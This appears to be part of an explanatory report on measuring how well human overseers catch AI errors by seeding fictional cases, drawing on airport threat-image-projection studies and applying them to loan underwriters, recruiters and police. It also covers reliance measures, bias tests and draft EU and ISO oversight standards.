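Airports have used seeded errors for years. Their X-ray software adds stored images of bombs, guns and knives to the images of passengers' bags, a method known as threat image projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that 1% to 4% of bags typically receive an added image. When a screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the system immediately shows her whether the software added the item. If it did, she inspects the bag again without the added image. If not, staff search the bag.

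The results have consequences. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many fictional threats to retrain and pass a test before they go back to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

Buser and colleagues checked whether the scores are meaningful, using about 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They began with reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. If a low score can lead to retraining, reliability should be at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9.

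Reliability rises with the length of the test. If a test has reliability r and the organisation makes it k times as long, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the new reliability:

new reliability = kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 therefore raises its reliability to about 0.82. The formula fitted the airport's data well. While screeners were missing more than 10% of the images, about 100 images per person gave a reliability of 0.7. Over the whole four years, a test needed an average of 214 images to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. These numbers won't transfer exactly to a bank, because reliability depends on how much the people tested differ. But they suggest that a score on 20 or 30 cases is far too unreliable to decide whether an underwriter keeps her job.

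The researchers then compared the scores with covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners' odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half with each standard deviation increase in their score on fictional threats. But they caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the fictional ones. A bank should expect an underwriter who catches 80% of seeded errors to catch a smaller share of real ones.

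The study could not measure false alarms, and this gap matters for AI oversight because a screener who pressed the button for every bag would have had a perfect score. The airport's system recorded only the total number of bags that screeners had rejected, and many of those contained too much liquid or a laptop that should have been taken out.

Seeding may also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for rare letters and mixed in extra searches that always contained a target, followed by feedback. The students then found more of the rare letters in the ordinary searches, with no detectable rise in false alarms. False alarms did rise in an earlier experiment with a similar method, and Becker's students made so few that a small rise would have been hard to see.

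When students had to look for both a T and an O, but only one of them appeared in the extra searches, they got no better at finding the other. If underwriters respond the same way, a bank that seeds only false debts might make its staff better at finding false debts but not other errors.

### How seeded cases can mislead or do harm

Artificial cases are often easy to recognise. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images from their own airport, and the screeners considered about a third of them unrealistic. A bomb might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse where no terrorist would put it. Screeners found 65% of images with loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those with a bag. If screeners learn to look for signs of editing, their scores will be a poor measure of how well they detect real bombs.

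A fictional loan file can have similar flaws, such as payslips that all share a creation date. Building complete files from real past errors should help. The bank can also ask a few underwriters who aren't taking the test to pick out the seeded files from a mixed pile. If they do much better than guessing, the seeded files need more work.

People also get used to the cases. At the airport in Buser's study, the average hit rate rose over the four years, and the number of images needed to reach a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. The screeners may have improved or just learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, which may not have been enough. A bank can replace the errors that almost everyone catches and keep the new cases out of its practice sessions.

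No real applicant should lose anything because of a test. A fictional candidate in a live recruitment round could take an interview place from a real person, so an employer should use vacancies it has already filled. A bank can put fictional applicants in an underwriter's normal queue, because it doesn't have a fixed number of loans to give out, but its software must stop the decisions on them from going any further. The bank should never change a real applicant's score for a test. The danger is much greater for a police force, because a planted match that reached an investigation could lead to an arrest. The force should therefore run its tests outside live cases, with photographs of volunteers. An organisation that reuses old files needs to remove names or have a lawful basis for using the personal data in them.

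Staff should know that seeded cases exist, as the airport's screeners did, but not which ones they are. However, Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as fictional images may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports no fictional image in it. They recommend continuing covert tests. At a bank, the equivalent would be a fictional application that goes through the whole process, including the scoring system. It would also show whether a badly wrong score ever reaches an underwriter.

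### A separate test for group bias

Seeded errors can't reveal bias between equally good applicants, so an employer has to test for it by comparing many decisions.

An employer can test whether recruiters correct a hiring tool's bias by using pairs of CVs that are identical except for a name or club membership that signals the applicant's gender or ethnic group. Half of the recruiters see one version of each CV and half see the other, so nobody notices the pairs. The employer sets the tool's ranking to favour one group and compares how often each version gets an interview invitation. If the favoured version gets one 60% of the time and the other 50%, the recruiters have let some of the bias through. Running the same test without a ranking would show how much of the gap comes from the recruiters themselves.

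The employer needs about 390 decisions on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Forty recruiters who each judged 20 CVs would provide just enough, or slightly too few because one recruiter's decisions tend to resemble each other. The result applies to the recruiters as a group and can't show which of them is biased. A smaller employer would have to rely on its real rejection rates over a longer period, or on a test that the provider runs for several customers.

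H and F can also differ by group. An underwriter with an overall H of 60% might correct 70% of wrong refusals for men and 50% for women. Measuring H for each group to within 10 points requires about as many seeded errors per group as the original test used in total. Police forces should also measure H and F by group when testing staff who review face matches.

### Why an overseer misses errors

H shows how many errors an overseer misses, but not why she misses them. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that help explain this. Both require her to answer before she sees the AI's advice. Relative self-reliance is the proportion of times she keeps her answer when it was right and the AI's is wrong. Relative AI reliance is the proportion of times she switches to the AI's answer when hers was wrong and the AI's is right. Someone who relies on AI appropriately scores high on both.

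Suppose an underwriter judges 100 files with wrong scores. She judges 70 correctly before seeing the score and keeps her answer in 56 of them afterwards. Her relative self-reliance is 80% (56 ÷ 70). If she accepts the wrong score in the other 30 files, her H is 56%. She missed 30 errors because she misjudged the file and 14 because she abandoned a correct answer after seeing the score. More practice in reading credit files might help with the 30. For the 14, the bank should check whether she is afraid to disagree, or whether the screen makes the score too prominent.

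On 100 files with correct scores, she disagrees with 25 at first, then changes her mind on 20 of those, so her relative AI reliance is also 80%. She still rejects five correct scores, so her F is 5%.

These measures suit a test better than daily work, because an overseer who answers first must read every case in full. They can also make an overseer look good even if her first answers are rarely right. If she had got only ten of the 100 wrong-score files right at first and kept all ten answers, her relative self-reliance would be 100% but her H would be only 10%. An organisation should therefore report these measures together with H and F.

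### Records that show competence

The most useful record for an authority or a court would give each overseer's H and F, the number and kinds of cases used to measure them, the model version and what the organisation did about poor results. Attendance lists and instructions are still worth keeping as background. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting who oversees what and how. Developers, deployers, auditors and regulators can use it to assess whether the arrangement is coherent, effective and feasible. An organisation could attach its test results to the completed template.

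Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argued in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (September 2026) that regulators can see procedure, such as whether an organisation assigned and trained someone, but that this is "a poor proxy" for the ability to override. On this view, a provider can credibly demonstrate its overseers' ability only by promising to pay if oversight fails, since a firm with poor overseers couldn't afford such a promise. The paper uses a mathematical model to examine how large a payment courts would enforce, but doesn't measure any overseers. The evidence it cites for the weakness of procedure is a study of 40 clinicians, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

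Bauer is right about procedure, but seeded tests offer another way to show ability. Their main weakness is that an organisation can set itself an easy test. An underwriter could score 95% on such a test by catching only obvious mistakes. The result would be more convincing if an outside auditor held the cases and chose when to use them.

### Standards still in draft

No European or international standard on human oversight appears to have been published in final form as of early December 2026. The harmonised standard on quality management has been in force since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

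The draft European standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, came out on 7 August and was open for comments until 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from Germany's standards body, DIN. DIN's table of contents for the draft lists testing for automation bias, training material, reviews of who is assigned to oversight, and the competence and independence of people who check biometric matches. The final version could follow fairly quickly, because a temporary fast track lets the European standards organisations skip the formal vote if the consultation goes well (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). They would then leave the comments for the next edition, so the first one might contain problems that reviewers had already pointed out.

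ISO/IEC's international draft, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comments until 16 February 2026. ISO/IEC says it applies to all types of organisation, but it offers only guidance, and following it would not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

Outsiders have found it hard to follow this work. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness from the organisations that write the standards. Even the draft European standard costs at least €105.20 from DIN.

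According to DIN, the European standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and it isn't specific to any sector. A bank that buys its scoring system may get better training material from a provider that follows the standard, but the bank will still have to test its own underwriters.
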